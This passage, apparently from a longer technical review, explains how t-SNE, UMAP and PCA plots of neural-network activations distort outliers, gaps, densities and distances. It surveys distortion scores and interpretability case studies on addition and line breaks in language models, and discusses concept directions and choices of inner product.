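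In many dimensions, a point's squared distance to the average is about half its squared distance to another point, so a point added at the average becomes the nearest neighbour of most of the data. If the other 399 points are treated as equally far away, t-SNE with a perplexity of 30 gives the added point about 55% of each point's affinity, leaving less than half to distinguish the two clusters. A researcher could cause this by accident by including the average activation vector in a plot as a reference point. UMAP reacted less to one such point, but several could change the shapes of its clusters considerably.

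t-SNE has the opposite problem with distant outliers, which it draws too close to the other points. Bergam and colleagues measured how far a point stands out by dividing the width of the gap between it and the other points by the diameter of those points (or by 1, if the diameter is less than 1). In a t-SNE plot with many points, this ratio cannot exceed about 3.3, however extreme the outlier was in the data. In their experiments, it rarely exceeded 0.2.

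The limit comes from how t-SNE divides up affinity. A point's shares add up to 1 however far away the other points are, so its affinities in the data always total at least 1/(2*n*). If the point were plotted far from the rest, its affinities on the page would total much less, so attraction would exceed repulsion and pull the point in.

They also plotted 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent. PCA kept most of the frauds apart from the other transactions, but t-SNE mixed them in. UMAP tends to place outliers even deeper inside clusters than t-SNE does. The extremely long first-token vectors in LLaMA-7B spoil a PCA plot but remain visible in it, whereas t-SNE could hide them and make the plot look tidy.

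One test used t-SNE to plot 2,225 BBC news articles, represented by vectors from the language model RoBERTa. Adding 220 points near averages of the data halved the silhouette score of the five news topics in the plot, but adding 1,100 distant outliers did not lower it.

### Where the map jumps

PCA gives a formula for placing any new point on the page. t-SNE and UMAP place only the points they are given, so it is hard to study what happens between those points. Liu and colleagues address this with the LOO-map, short for "leave one out". They add one new point to the data, keep the existing points fixed on the page, and find the best position for the new one. Repeating this for every possible new point gives a map from the whole original space to the page. Keeping the existing points fixed is a reasonable approximation, because adding a point and rerunning t-SNE moved the others by only 3–7%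 of the plot's overall size in their tests.

They then moved a new point in a straight line from the centre of one of their two overlapping clouds to the centre of the other. Its position in the plot stayed with one cluster until the point was almost halfway across, then jumped to the other cluster when the point moved 1% farther.

The jump follows from how attraction on the page depends on distance. When two points are far apart, their attraction is roughly inversely proportional to the distance between them. Two clusters pull equally on a point midway between them, but any small move towards one strengthens that cluster's pull and weakens the other's, so the midpoint is unstable. If the pull grew with distance, as it does for a spring, the point could rest in the middle. Liu and colleagues call the jump an overconfidence-inducing discontinuity, because a point that belongs partly to both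 clusters appears to belong to only one.

The small fragments have another cause, which is a perplexity set too low. t-SNE's loss function then has many shallow local minima, and points get stuck in them. Liu and colleagues call this a fracture-inducing discontinuity.

#### Two diagnostic scores

Each kind of jump has its own score, calculated for every point without using any labels:

- The perturbation score measures how far a point moves on the page when its original vector moves a moderate distance. A high score means that the point is close to a jump between clusters.
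- The singularity score measures how sensitive a point's position is to an extremely small change. High scores scattered at random over the plot are a sign of false fragments.

Gauss's theorem allows a perfect flat map of a rolled-up sheet, but t-SNE tore a sample of 1,000 points from such a sheet into two pieces. The perturbation score was useful here because the points with high scores lay along the tear. Two of the three other diagnostics that Liu and colleagues tried marked most of the points as unreliable, which would not help a reader find the tear.

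They also tested the score on activations from an image classifier. They plotted its vectors for ordinary test images, such as trucks and deer, alongside those for pictures of textures, which the classifier had not learned to recognise. Some of the textures landed inside the compact clusters for trucks, deer and cars. Within these three clusters, a texture had a higher perturbation score than an ordinary image about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A high score is therefore a reason to doubt a point's placement, but it doesn't establish where the point belongs.

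The singularity score helps choose a perplexity. As the perplexity rises, the highest scores fall quickly and then level off, and Liu and colleagues recommend a value near the bend. For 421 mouse stem cells, this gave a perplexity of 25, whereas another method chose 3. At 25, the plotted distances from a cell to its neighbours correlated at 0.56 with the original distances, compared with 0.50 at 3. Poor starting positions can cause distortions that neither score detects.

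Saidi and colleagues try to prevent the tears instead. Their method, EmbedOR, lengthens the links in the neighbour graph that look like bridges between separate groups, then runs a variant of t-SNE on the resulting distances. They identify these links using Ollivier–Ricci curvature, which compares the neighbours of a link's two ends. This curvature is a property of graphs, different from the Gaussian curvature in Gauss's theorem.

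### Sizes and densities

The area a cluster covers in a t-SNE or UMAP plot is a poor measure of how spread out the cluster was in the original data. Both methods adjust the distance scale for each point, and as *Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) and its Variants* (2021) explains, this cancels differences in density. In the example with 40 points, both clusters shrank to single spots whether their members were 1 apart or 31.64 apart.

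Several variants try to restore this information. In 2021, Narayan and colleagues introduced den-SNE and densMAP, based on t-SNE and UMAP respectively. Both methods compute each point's local radius, its average distance to its neighbours, and reward plots in which the logarithms of these radii correlate with those in the original data. *DMT-Dens* (2026) compares how well different methods preserve local density on eight datasets. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, the correlation was 0.26 with t-SNE and −0.11 with UMAP, but about 0.8 with den-SNE and densMAP. But on an artificial tree-shaped dataset, t-SNE reached 0.79 and densMAP only 0.64.

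A high correlation still allows large errors in size. If three clusters have local radii of 1, 10 and 100, drawing them with radii of 1, 2 and 4 gives a perfect correlation between the logarithms. *DR-SNE* (2026) therefore compares the relative radii point by point, so this compression counts as an error. *ScaleMAP* (2026) reports that densMAP also scatters some points far from their true neighbours, because the reward for density competes with UMAP's other forces. ScaleMAP instead builds the original local radii into the distances on the page and leaves the rest of UMAP unchanged.

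None of these methods can preserve both radius and density in the strict sense of points per unit of volume. Halving all the distances in a 20-dimensional cluster makes it about a million times denser, but the same change makes it only four times denser on a page. A plot that shows local radius correctly therefore greatly understates differences in density.

### How researchers read the plots

Many published analyses rely on features that these methods do not preserve. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed 136 papers from the main journals and conferences on data visualisation, where researchers should know the methods well. t-SNE appeared in 75 and UMAP in 31. They sorted what researchers did with their plots into seven tasks and used earlier experiments to judge which methods suited each one.

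| Task | Better suited, according to Jeon and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Finding a point's neighbours | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Finding outliers | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Finding clusters | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Comparing distances between points | PCA, MDS |
| Judging how well known classes separate | PCA, MDS |
| Comparing distances between clusters | PCA, MDS |
| Comparing the densities of clusters | PCA, MDS |

Researchers mostly chose suitable methods for the first three tasks but often used t-SNE and UMAP for the other four as well. About 44% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method. About half of the papers that applied PCA or MDS also used them unsuitably. The classification is coarse because it is based only on the method used for each plot. Jeon and colleagues could not account for the settings because nearly all the papers left them out.

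The advice on outliers conflicts with the results of Bergam and colleagues. That advice is based mainly on an experiment in which people identified outliers more accurately with t-SNE and UMAP than with PCA. Both findings can be true because a point slightly outside a cluster differs from one extremely far away. For extreme outliers, the proof and the fraud example are strong reasons not to rely on t-SNE.

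Jeon and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers who use these methods, and the answers help to explain the misuse. Eight had adjusted the settings by hand to get a plot that was easy to interpret or looked good, with well-separated groups. Four did so without understanding what the settings do. Such tuning favours separation between groups, which t-SNE exaggerates. In the example with 40 points, lowering the perplexity from 35 to 25 more than doubles the gap for the same data. Three participants used UMAP partly because they expected reviewers to question a less familiar method. The team also interviewed eight experts on such methods, five of whom blamed the misuse on the convenience of t-SNE and UMAP software.

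Such misreadings can matter outside research on methods. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* describes how a project to sequence the genomes of a million people in the United States was criticised for publishing a UMAP plot coloured by self-reported race. The sharp divisions between the plot's apparent clusters of people were an artefact of UMAP, and the plot included no warning of this.

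### What is left to rely on

t-SNE preserves neighbour relations only in part. It assigns the highest affinities to a point's closest neighbours in the data and penalises separating those pairs most heavily. A flat plot cannot keep all of them together, and in the cell data described earlier, most of a cell's ten nearest neighbours changed. Two points side by side in a plot are therefore likely to come from the same group, but they need not be more similar than other pairs in that group.

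Membership in a distinct cluster is the most dependable feature of a t-SNE or UMAP plot, and both theorems and experiments support it. It is least dependable for points that lay between clusters or far from all of them in the original data, because t-SNE tends to attach both kinds to some cluster. Ordinary t-SNE and UMAP plots give no reliable information about the width of the gaps between clusters, or about the clusters' size or density.

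The original vectors contain information that the plot leaves out. Silhouette scores calculated from them are 0.67 for one of the 40-point datasets and 0.004 for the other. Noise in many dimensions also lowers the score, so real groups can score low. To test whether faint groups are real, one can define them on half of the data and check whether they appear in the other half.

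## PCA and UMAP plots of the same activations, and how their distortion is measured

If a PCA plot shows an empty gap between two groups of points, the groups are at least that far apart in the original space. PCA drops some perpendicular directions and leaves the others unchanged, so it can't move two points farther apart. A PCA plot without a gap is much weaker evidence that the groups overlap, because they may differ in a direction that PCA dropped. UMAP can open a gap where the data have none, and it can also draw dissimilar points on the same spot.

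When two methods show the same pattern, the strength of the evidence therefore depends on which errors the methods share.

### Spacing tokens that PCA hides

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) studied a transformer with only 3 million parameters. It has two layers and no MLPs. Each layer has eight attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention component.

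Each point in their plots stands for a token in a passage, and its 16 coordinates are susceptibilities, one for each head, rather than activations. A susceptibility measures how, when the weights change slightly, the harm that changes to that head do to the model's predictions in general varies with the model's error on this token compared with its average error. A negative value means that changes to the head that harm the model overall harm its prediction of this token even more, so the head helps to predict it. Two points are close together if the model relies on its heads in similar ways to predict the two tokens, regardless of their activation vectors.

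UMAP arranged 260,000 tokens in three dimensions as a long, thin body with a flap that the researchers call the spacing fin. The fin consists of blank characters, such as spaces, that follow other blank characters. Tokens farther out along the fin have more blank characters before them. The fin disappears in a plot of the first three principal components, even though these account for 98.4% of the variance, and its tokens form a dense clump inside one end of the body.

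A PCA plot can capture a high share of the variance and still show the wrong neighbours. The points spread about 17 times as far along the first component as along the fourth. But with 260,000 points, each has many others at nearly the same position along the first three components, and small differences in the remaining 13 directions determine which of them are nearest. UMAP starts from the nearest neighbours, so it can show a group that accounts for very little of the variance. The PCA plot is therefore not evidence against the fin.

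Wang and colleagues varied the number of neighbours that UMAP uses from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and dismissed any pattern that did not appear at every setting. This guards against a badly chosen setting, but not against errors that UMAP makes at all settings. The order along the fin is stronger evidence, because UMAP was not given the number of preceding blanks. They also averaged the 16 susceptibilities without using a plot and found that the averages shift as the number of preceding blanks grows.

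Three more models, trained from different random starting points, also had a fin. In the main model, a cluster of spacing tokens broke away from the body during training and later rejoined it as the fin. Something similar happened in only one of the other three, so the detachment is less certain than the fin itself. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model counts spaces, but they have not found a mechanism. Long runs of spaces are also easy to predict, which might be enough to set these tokens apart.

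### Strands in a plot of addition

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, gave 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers to the model Qwen3-4B. They plotted its final-layer activations, each a vector of 2,560 numbers, at the point where it produces the fifth digit of the answer. That digit depends on the sum of the digits in its column and on the carry (0, 1 or 2) from the columns to the right.

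The UMAP plot has ten regions, one for each digit the model can produce, and each region contains three bands, one for each carry. Points with the same column sum form a strand that runs from region to region. If the digits in the column add up to 1, for example, the answer is 1, 2 or 3 depending on the carry, so the strand runs through those three regions in order. Most of the model's errors are off by one, and they lie mainly where a strand crosses from one region to the next.

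PCA showed the digit regions but not the strands. Its first two components account for only 18% of the variance, and Wen and colleagues take its failure as a sign that the structure is nonlinear. But ten equidistant clusters of equal size would give a similar percentage without any curved structure. Two components capture 2/9 (22%) of the variance among their centres, and scatter within the clusters lowers the share. Logistic regression, which is also linear, predicted the carry from the same activation vectors with 96.8% accuracy. Some linear projection would therefore show the carry quite well, but the first two principal components follow directions with more variance. PCA may have failed to show the strands only because two dimensions are too few.

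t-SNE produced the same regions and bands as UMAP. This rules out a quirk of UMAP alone, but the two methods are not independent, because both start from nearest neighbours. Their agreement is good evidence that activation vectors with the same digit and carry are close together. It is weaker evidence on whether the strands are continuous between regions, because both methods tend to exaggerate the separation between groups.

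The checks outside the plots address continuity more directly. Wen and colleagues define the carry potential as the amount that the columns to the right add to the current column, before rounding down. A carry potential of 1.51, for example, gives a carry of 1. They measured each vector's cosine distance, in all 2,560 dimensions, from the centre of one cluster on its strand. For most strands, the distances form a V when plotted against the carry potential. Three separate clusters would also give a rough V, so the result supports a continuous strand only to the extent that distance changes within each cluster.

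The model's mistakes provide evidence that does not depend on geometry. Errors were most common when the carry potential was close to a whole number, as we would expect if the model estimates a continuous quantity with a small error and then rounds it down. A curve based on this explanation, with a typical error of 0.05, fitted the error rates with an R² of 0.80.

The researchers also moved activation vectors along the straight line between two neighbouring clusters. For two wrong answers near the boundary, shifts of about 0.1 and 0.3 changed the digit, whereas changing two correct answers farther from it took shifts of about 0.5. These four examples support the order of the points along the strand, but they don't test whether the strand bends.

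### Layouts that change from run to run

Ning and colleagues found a split between the outputs of attention components and MLPs in both PCA and UMAP plots. A gap in a PCA plot is normally strong evidence, but their PCA plots show vectors averaged over many passages. Averaging over 64 passages, as they did for LLaMA-7B, can shrink random scatter by a factor of eight and separate two clouds that overlapped before averaging. Their UMAP plots show individual vectors, and the split appeared in every run. The two kinds of plot make up for each other's weaknesses, although a linear classifier tested on individual vectors would check the split more directly.

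Other features of the LLaMA-7B plots changed between runs. In each run, UMAP built a layout from a random 100,000 of the 5.8 million vectors and then added another 500,000 to it. In three of the six runs shown, a few distant outliers squeezed all the other points into a smaller area. When the initial layout used 500,000 vectors, this happened in nearly every run. About 40 vectors that cause such outliers among the 5.8 million would explain both results, since a sample of 100,000 would miss all 40 about half the time and a sample of 500,000 only about 3% of the time.

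Ning and colleagues traced some of the outliers in one run. One was the full stop at the end of a recipe title, and 134 others were vertical bars in another passage. The bars' vectors had cosine similarities of about 0.9 with one another, but the full stop's similarity to one of the bars was only 0.08. UMAP nevertheless drew the full stop and the bars almost on top of each other, so a reader of the plot would have seen one unusual group instead of two unrelated ones.

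The researchers ruled out one explanation, that the outliers were vectors of almost zero length with meaningless directions. Adjusting UMAP's settings for a day did not remove the problem. Repeated runs showed which features were stable, but a stable feature can still be an error that UMAP makes every time.

### Trustworthiness and continuity

Researchers often support a plot with a score. The trustworthiness score penalises false neighbours, which are points close together on the page that were not close in the original space. For each of *n* points, one takes its *k* nearest neighbours on the page. If one of these is not among the *k* nearest in the original space, its original rank *r* is greater than *k*, and the penalty is *r* − *k*. The score is

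1 − 2 / (*nk*(2*n* − 3*k* − 1)) × (sum of all penalties)

Continuity swaps the roles of the page and the original space, so it penalises a plot for separating points that were neighbours in the original space. For a globe, a plot of the first two principal components has low trustworthiness because it lays one half of the sphere over the other, but its continuity stays high. A chart of latitude and longitude creates few false neighbours, but it has lower continuity because it separates neighbours on either side of its cut.

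Wen and colleagues compared their plots by trustworthiness with *k* = 50. Rearranging the trustworthiness formula gives the average penalty per plotted neighbour, assuming 10,000 points.

| Plot | Trustworthiness | Average penalty, in ranks |
|---|---|---|
| UMAP | 0.9953 | 47 |
| t-SNE | 0.9907 | 92 |
| PCA | 0.8633 | 1,360 |
| Random layout | about 0.50 | 4,950 |

A random layout scores about 0.5, so in practice scores fall between about 0.5 and 1. A plot with many errors can still score close to 1. If a plot replaced every point's 50 nearest neighbours with the next 50, all its neighbours would be false, but it would still score 0.9974.

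Errors of this size matter little for the bands. With ten digits and three carries, a band has about 330 points, so a neighbour that is 47 ranks too far away usually still belongs to the same band. The score therefore supports the bands, but it is weak evidence for the exact order of points within them. It also can't show whether UMAP has torn a strand apart, because a tear separates true neighbours, which only continuity penalises.

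### Stress and the size of the plot

Stress compares distances instead of neighbours. Its usual form, which was applied earlier to three equidistant points, is called normalised stress. Despite the name, it depends on the size of the plot. With those points on a line at 0, 1 and 2, the stress was 0.58. Enlarging the plot ten times, so that the points are at 0, 10 and 20, raises it to 13.2. Putting all three points on the same spot gives a stress of 1, which is a better score than that of the enlarged plot.

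Published comparisons can go wrong in the same way, because each plotting method produces coordinates on its own scale. Smelser, Miller and Kobourov (*"Normalized Stress" is Not Normalized*, 2024) compared MDS, t-SNE and a random layout on a dataset of iris flowers. They could produce all six rankings of the three by stress just by resizing the plots. When they enlarged all three plots more than ninefold, the random layout had the lowest stress.

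The solution they propose is to multiply all page distances by the factor α that makes the stress as small as possible. If *d* is a pair's original distance and *e* its distance on the page, this factor is α = Σ*de* / Σ*e*², summed over all pairs, and the stress becomes

√(1 − (Σ*de*)² / (Σ*d*² Σ*e*²))

This value is the same at every size. For the three points on a line, α is 2/3 and the stress is 0.33.

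Even the corrected stress should be compared with that of a random layout. Scattering many points that are equidistant in the original space at random over a disc gives a corrected stress of about 0.42, although the layout contains no information about the data. Since activation vectors can be close to equidistant, a stress of 0.4 may be hardly better than chance.

### False patterns behind good scores

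A distortion score averaged over all points or pairs can miss a pattern that is obvious to a viewer. In *Measuring Distortion in the Empty Regions of Dimensionality Reduction Scatterplots*, Ros, Arleo and Paulovich (2026) placed 2,000 points at random on a flat square in three-dimensional space. PCA reproduced the square perfectly. t-SNE broke it into clumps separated by gaps, yet its stress and trustworthiness scores were barely worse than PCA's. Narrow gaps change most distances only slightly, and most points keep neighbours that were originally close.

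Their own measure, the Gap Index, concerns the empty space between the points. It has four steps:

1. Divide the plot into triangles with the points as corners, so that no triangle contains another point.
2. Calculate each triangle's share *s* of the total area on the page.
3. Find the triangle with the same three corners in the original space, and calculate its share *t* of the total area of those triangles. The three distances between the corners are enough for this.
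4. Divide the sum of |*s* − *t*| over all triangles by the sum of the larger of *s* and *t*.

The result is 0 if every triangle has the right share, and higher values are worse. A map of the triangles, with stretched ones in red and compressed ones in blue, shows where the errors are.

In another test, Ros and colleagues used MDS to plot 5,000 points from inside a 200-dimensional ball. They then gradually shifted the points to make their distances from 50 randomly chosen points more accurate, which opened conspicuous gaps elsewhere. Stress, trustworthiness and continuity hardly changed, but the Gap Index rose from 0.444 to 0.745, which means that the share of area in the wrong triangles rose from 29% to 59%.

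The test is less impressive than it looks because, as Ros and colleagues acknowledge, the original triangles in such high-dimensional data can all have similar areas. The index then mainly measures how unevenly the points are spread on the page. The index also ignores shape. Lambert's cylindrical map of the globe badly distorts shapes far from the equator, but with enough points it would score almost perfectly because it preserves areas.

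Ros and colleagues applied the index to a t-SNE plot of 10,000 activation vectors, each with 64 numbers, from a network that recognises handwritten digits. In the plot, the ten digits formed clusters of similar density with wide gaps between them. The coloured triangles showed that t-SNE had stretched some gaps more than others, so 4 and 9 were closer together in the activations than they appeared, as were 5 and 8. The vectors for the digit 1 were more tightly packed than the plot suggested, and those for 5 were more spread out.

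Cluster scores can rank the wrong plot first. In *Class Angular Distortion Index for Dimensionality Reduction*, Gunaratne, Kobourov and Miller (2026) used points from five nested spheres. The silhouette score ranked UMAP first because UMAP drew the spheres as five separate blobs, which loses the nesting. Another score, which compares the clusters' centres, ranked a random layout first because the five spheres share a centre.

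Their alternative index compares angles in the plot with the same angles in the original space. Each angle is measured at a point in one cluster, between the directions to two points in another. A layout with visible nesting ranked first on this index, but the ranking alone proves little because the method that produced the layout minimises the index. The index does respond to a relation that the other scores don't capture, though it requires cluster labels.

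### Tissot's ellipses in high dimensions

*Hypertrix* (Raval, Viegas and Wattenberg, 2024) adapted Tissot's ellipses from maps to plots of high-dimensional data. Raval's essay *Seeing Through the Projection* (2024) explains that one replaces the small circle on the globe with a small ball in the original space and checks what shape the ball takes in the plot.

t-SNE provides no formula for this, so Hypertrix estimates the shape from the points. It lays a grid over the plot. For each cell, it takes the points in and around the cell and finds the linear map that best predicts their positions on the page from their original coordinates. The map's two stretch factors are the half-axes of the ellipse. The colour of the ellipse shows the ratio between the points' average distance in the original space and on the page.

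An ellipse completely describes the local distortion of a globe map, but it can't do so in high dimensions. A linear map from 4,096 dimensions to two sends 4,094 perpendicular directions to zero, and the ellipse doesn't show them. If the points spread in all directions and there are enough of them for an exact fit, every ellipse on a PCA plot is a circle of radius 1, even though the plot leaves out thousands of dimensions. Identical circles everywhere on a globe map would mean that it had no distortion, which Gauss's theorem rules out.

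#### The dispute about the digit 1

Raval and colleagues applied Hypertrix to a t-SNE plot of MNIST images of handwritten digits. The ellipses showed that the cluster for the digit 1 was more compact in the original data than the other clusters.

*FADEx* (Meneses, Ortigossa and colleagues, 2026) disputes Hypertrix's results for the digit 1 cluster. FADEx fits a separate linear map for every point, using the point's nearest neighbours in the original space and giving closer ones more weight. It penalises large stretch factors to keep the fit stable, and its distortion score is the larger of the map's two stretch factors. On the same kind of plot, with 5,000 images, Hypertrix drew large, elongated ellipses over the digit 1, while FADEx found little distortion there.

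They blame three features of Hypertrix:

- Above 50 dimensions, it first applies PCA to the whole dataset, which can remove directions that matter within one cluster.
- It does not convert the fitted map back to the original coordinates, so the ellipses describe the step from the PCA space to the page.
- It chooses neighbours on the page, where t-SNE may have put dissimilar images side by side.

Meneses and colleagues also found that the published formula for the half-axes is the inverse of the one in the code. For stretch factors of 2 and ½, the code draws half-axes of 2 and ½, as Tissot would, while the formula gives ½ and 2. They assume that the formula contains a misprint.

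These objections to the method are reasonable, but the digit 1 could still be compact. t-SNE enlarges compact clusters, so one would expect large ellipses over such a cluster. Ros and colleagues also found that the digit 1 was more compact than t-SNE drew it, though in a network's activations rather than in the images. FADEx is not a firm standard either. On MNIST with t-SNE, its score had a correlation of only 0.60 with the ratio of average distances on the page to those in the original space. Across seven datasets, the correlation ranged from 0.37 to 0.92. Calculating the average distance between images of the digit 1 from their pixels, and comparing it with the same average for other digits, would settle whether the digit 1 is compact without any plot.

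The FADEx score leaves out the smaller stretch factor, so a neighbourhood squashed into a line can have the same score as one drawn correctly. Because a t-SNE plot has no fixed scale, a score of 1 doesn't reliably mean no stretching, as it is supposed to, and scores are only useful for comparing places within one plot. The method also assumes that nearby points move smoothly to nearby places on the page. t-SNE can violate this with sudden jumps between clusters, where no linear map fits well.

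### Correcting distances on the page

Local stretch factors can also correct a plot. The `distortions` software package estimates them without fitting a map from thousands of coordinates. The notebook *Density Preservation in a Gaussian Mixture Dataset* uses it to draw an ellipse at each point, showing what a circle of radius 1 in the original space becomes in the plot. *Comparing t-SNE Hyperparameters in the Hydra Atlas* applies the package to cells from Hydra, a small freshwater animal. It explains that the package starts from a graph Laplacian, which summarises which points were neighbours in the original space and how strongly they were connected.

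The calculation is short if the data lie on a two-dimensional surface. For each close neighbour of a point, let *u* and *v* be its horizontal and vertical offsets from the point on the page. The graph supplies the weights for averaging *u*², *uv* and *v*² over the neighbours. If the neighbours lie in all directions at a small distance ρ along the surface, and the stretch factors are *a* horizontally and *b* vertically, then the averages are *a*²ρ²/2, 0 and *b*²ρ²/2. If the ellipse's axes are tilted, the average of *uv* is nonzero and, together with the other two, determines the tilt. Three averages per point are therefore enough to recover the ellipse.

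A small step on the page then has a corrected length *ds*, where

*ds*² = *du*²/*a*² + *dv*²/*b*²

On the Mercator map at 60° north, *a* and *b* are both 2, so every centimetre counts as half a centimetre. On Lambert's cylindrical map at the same latitude, a centimetre counts as half a centimetre from east to west and as two from north to south. The length of a path is the sum of its corrected steps, and the length of the shortest path between two points estimates their intrinsic distance.

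This correction does not contradict Gauss's theorem, because the page no longer has a single scale. The correction formula is Gauss's formula for a small step, with *E* = 1/*a*², *F* = 0 and *G* = 1/*b*²; if the ellipse is tilted, *F* is non-zero. Gaussian curvature depends only on *E*, *F*, *G* and their rates of change, so one could in principle calculate the original surface's curvature from the flat plot and its ellipses. This would be difficult with noisy estimates, because the calculation uses second rates of change.

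The correction can't restore dimensions that the plot has lost. If the data vary in 20 dimensions, a short step on the page may correspond to a long step in the original space, mostly in directions the plot doesn't show. The corrected distance is then only a lower limit, even with perfect estimates. Two points drawn on the same spot have a corrected distance of zero, so the correction would leave the error almost unchanged for the full stop and the vertical bars in LLaMA-7B.

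## Concept directions: what a linear projection keeps exactly

A linear projection such as PCA changes distances and angles, but it keeps straight lines exactly straight, parallel lines exactly parallel, and the midpoint of a segment exactly in the middle. Sunlight does the same when it casts the shadow of a wire frame on flat ground. The exception is a line that the projection collapses to a point, like a wire that points at the sun and casts only a dot.

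This follows from one line of algebra. A linear map *P* sends the point a fraction *t* of the way from *x* to *y* to

*P*(*x* + *t*(*y* − *x*)) = *Px* + *t*(*Py* − *Px*)

which is the same fraction of the way from *Px* to *Py*. Not every map that keeps lines straight does this. Projecting half the globe from its centre draws great circles as straight lines, but the midpoint of an arc running 60° out from the middle of the map lands only a third of the way along.

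If the step from "man" to "woman" equals the step from "king" to "queen", every linear plot shows the two steps as parallel arrows of equal length, or as dots if the plot drops that direction. But two arrows that match in a plot may still differ in the directions it drops.

A linear projection can completely change angles and distances. The points (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1) are 2 apart, and their directions from the origin are perpendicular, but a plot of the first two coordinates puts both at (1, 0).

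### When a decision boundary appears as a line

A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The points whose total equals the threshold form a flat boundary called a hyperplane. The weights form a vector perpendicular to this boundary, called its normal.

Suppose the coordinates are *x*, *y* and *z*, and a rule accepts points where *x* + *z* > 1, so the normal to its boundary is (1, 0, 1). In a plot of *x* against *z*, the boundary is a straight line with accepted points on one side and rejected points on the other. A plot of *x* against *y* shows no such line, because the normal does not lie in the plotted plane, and any spot can hold points of both kinds. For example, the rule accepts (1, 0, 1), where *x* + *z* = 2, and rejects (1, 0, −1), where *x* + *z* = 0, but both points appear at *x* = 1, *y* = 0. Fewer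 positions are ambiguous if *z* varies little. If *z* stays between −0.1 and 0.1, the plot leaves the classification uncertain only for points with *x* between 0.9 and 1.1.

A researcher who has fitted a linear classifier can always show its boundary in a plot by using the boundary's normal as one axis. A clean split in that plot is weak evidence if the classifier was fitted to the plotted points. In 4,096 dimensions, a hyperplane can split up to 4,097 points into any two groups, unless the points have a special arrangement.

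### The line-break decision in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Gurnee and colleagues found a boundary of this kind in their study of line breaks. To decide whether to start a new line, the model must compare the number of characters remaining with the length of the next word. In the prompt about aluminum, 8 characters remain and the next word needs 10, including a space and a full stop.

Activation vectors from about 90% of the way through the model were averaged for each number of characters remaining on the line and for each length of the next token, from 1 to 15. The two sets of averages form two gently bent curves in nearly perpendicular subspaces. When every average from one set is added to every average from the other and the sums are plotted in three principal components, a plane separates the combinations where the next token fits on the line from those where it does not.

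Let *a* be the step for one more character remaining and *b* the step for one more character in the next word. With *i* characters remaining and a word of length *j*, the vector is *ia* + *jb*. If *a* and *b* were the same, the vector would depend only on *i* + *j*, so a 3-character word with 5 characters left would look the same as a 5-character word with 3 left. If *a* and *b* have length 1 and meet at an angle θ, one more remaining character moves the point sin(θ/2) further from the boundary. This distance is 0.71 at 90° but only 0.17 at 20°, where a little noise would cause mistakes. If *a* and *b* pointed in opposite directions, the distance would be 1, but the vector would contain only the difference between the two counts.

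The plot splits cleanly partly because it was made by adding averages, which produces a regular grid. Real data is a better test, and there the same plane achieved an AUC of 0.91. AUC is the chance that a random position followed by a line break scores higher than a random position that is not. Guessing would give 0.5. Some errors arise because the test uses the true next word, which the model does not always predict correctly.

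An AUC does not establish that the model uses this plane, but separate evidence indicates that it combines the two quantities. Gurnee and colleagues traced which sparse features influenced the prediction in the aluminum prompt. The most influential feature is active when the next word would overrun the line, and its two strongest inputs are one feature for the word "aluminum" and one for the approaching end of the line.

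### The same model with different distances

So far, we have judged plots against straight-line distances in the representation space. But we can change these distances without changing anything the model does.

Replacing every activation vector (*x*, *y*) with (*x* + 3*y*, *y*) leaves (1, 0) where it is and moves (0, 1) to (3, 1). If the next layer begins by subtracting three times the second number from the first, it recovers the original vectors, and the output is the same for every input. But the replacement increases the distance between the two vectors from 1.41 to 2.24 and reduces the angle between them from 90° to 18°.

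Any invertible linear change of coordinates can be undone in this way. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) sorts common measurements by the changes of coordinates that leave them unchanged. The relations that stay the same under every invertible linear change are largely the ones that a linear plot keeps.

| Relation | Kept by a linear plot | Kept by any invertible linear change | Kept by a rotation |
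|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines, midpoints, parallels | yes, unless a direction collapses | yes | yes |
| Separation of two groups by a hyperplane | if its normal lies in the plotted plane | yes | yes |
| Angles, cosine similarity | no | no | yes |
| Nearest neighbours | no | no | yes |
| Distances | no | no | yes |

The choice of view is less reliable because it can depend on how the coordinates are scaled. Multiplying one coordinate by 100 can make it the first principal component and can also change t-SNE and UMAP plots.

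Yao and colleagues also warn against treating a probe and a steering vector as the same kind of vector. A researcher adds a steering vector to an activation vector to change the model's behaviour, while a probe's weights multiply the activation vector. If a change of coordinates makes one coordinate ten times larger, the steering vector's entry there grows tenfold and the probe's weight shrinks tenfold, so both have the same effect as before. But if both were (1, 1) before the change, their cosine similarity falls from 1 to about 0.2.

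### Choosing an inner product

An inner product is a rule for multiplying two vectors to give a number, and it defines lengths and angles. The most common is the dot product. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that training does not determine which inner product to use. A language model scores each word by the dot product of its final activation vector with a vector for that word, and training depends only on the resulting probabilities. Transforming the word vectors and applying a compensating transformation to the activations leaves every probability unchanged.

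They propose choosing the inner product by meaning. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely without the other, as language and gender do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". A causal inner product makes the directions of all such pairs perpendicular. Assuming that one concept's value for a random vocabulary word is uninformative about the other's, they derive a family of candidates and use the simplest:

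⟨*u*, *v*⟩ = *u*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*v*

where *C* is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. This amounts to whitening, which means rescaling the space until the vocabulary varies equally in every direction, and then taking the ordinary dot product. A linear change of coordinates changes *C* too, and the two changes cancel, so these angles do not depend on the coordinates. But whitening makes a PCA plot of the vocabulary arbitrary, as with equidistant points.

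"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested 27 concepts in Llama 2 7B and found that most of their directions were nearly perpendicular to one another. The exceptions often made sense. For example, capitalisation was linked to language, since German capitalises all nouns. Adding a large enough multiple of the male-to-female vector to the final activation for "Long live the" made "queen" replace "king" as the most likely next word, but hardly changed the relative probability of "king" and "King".

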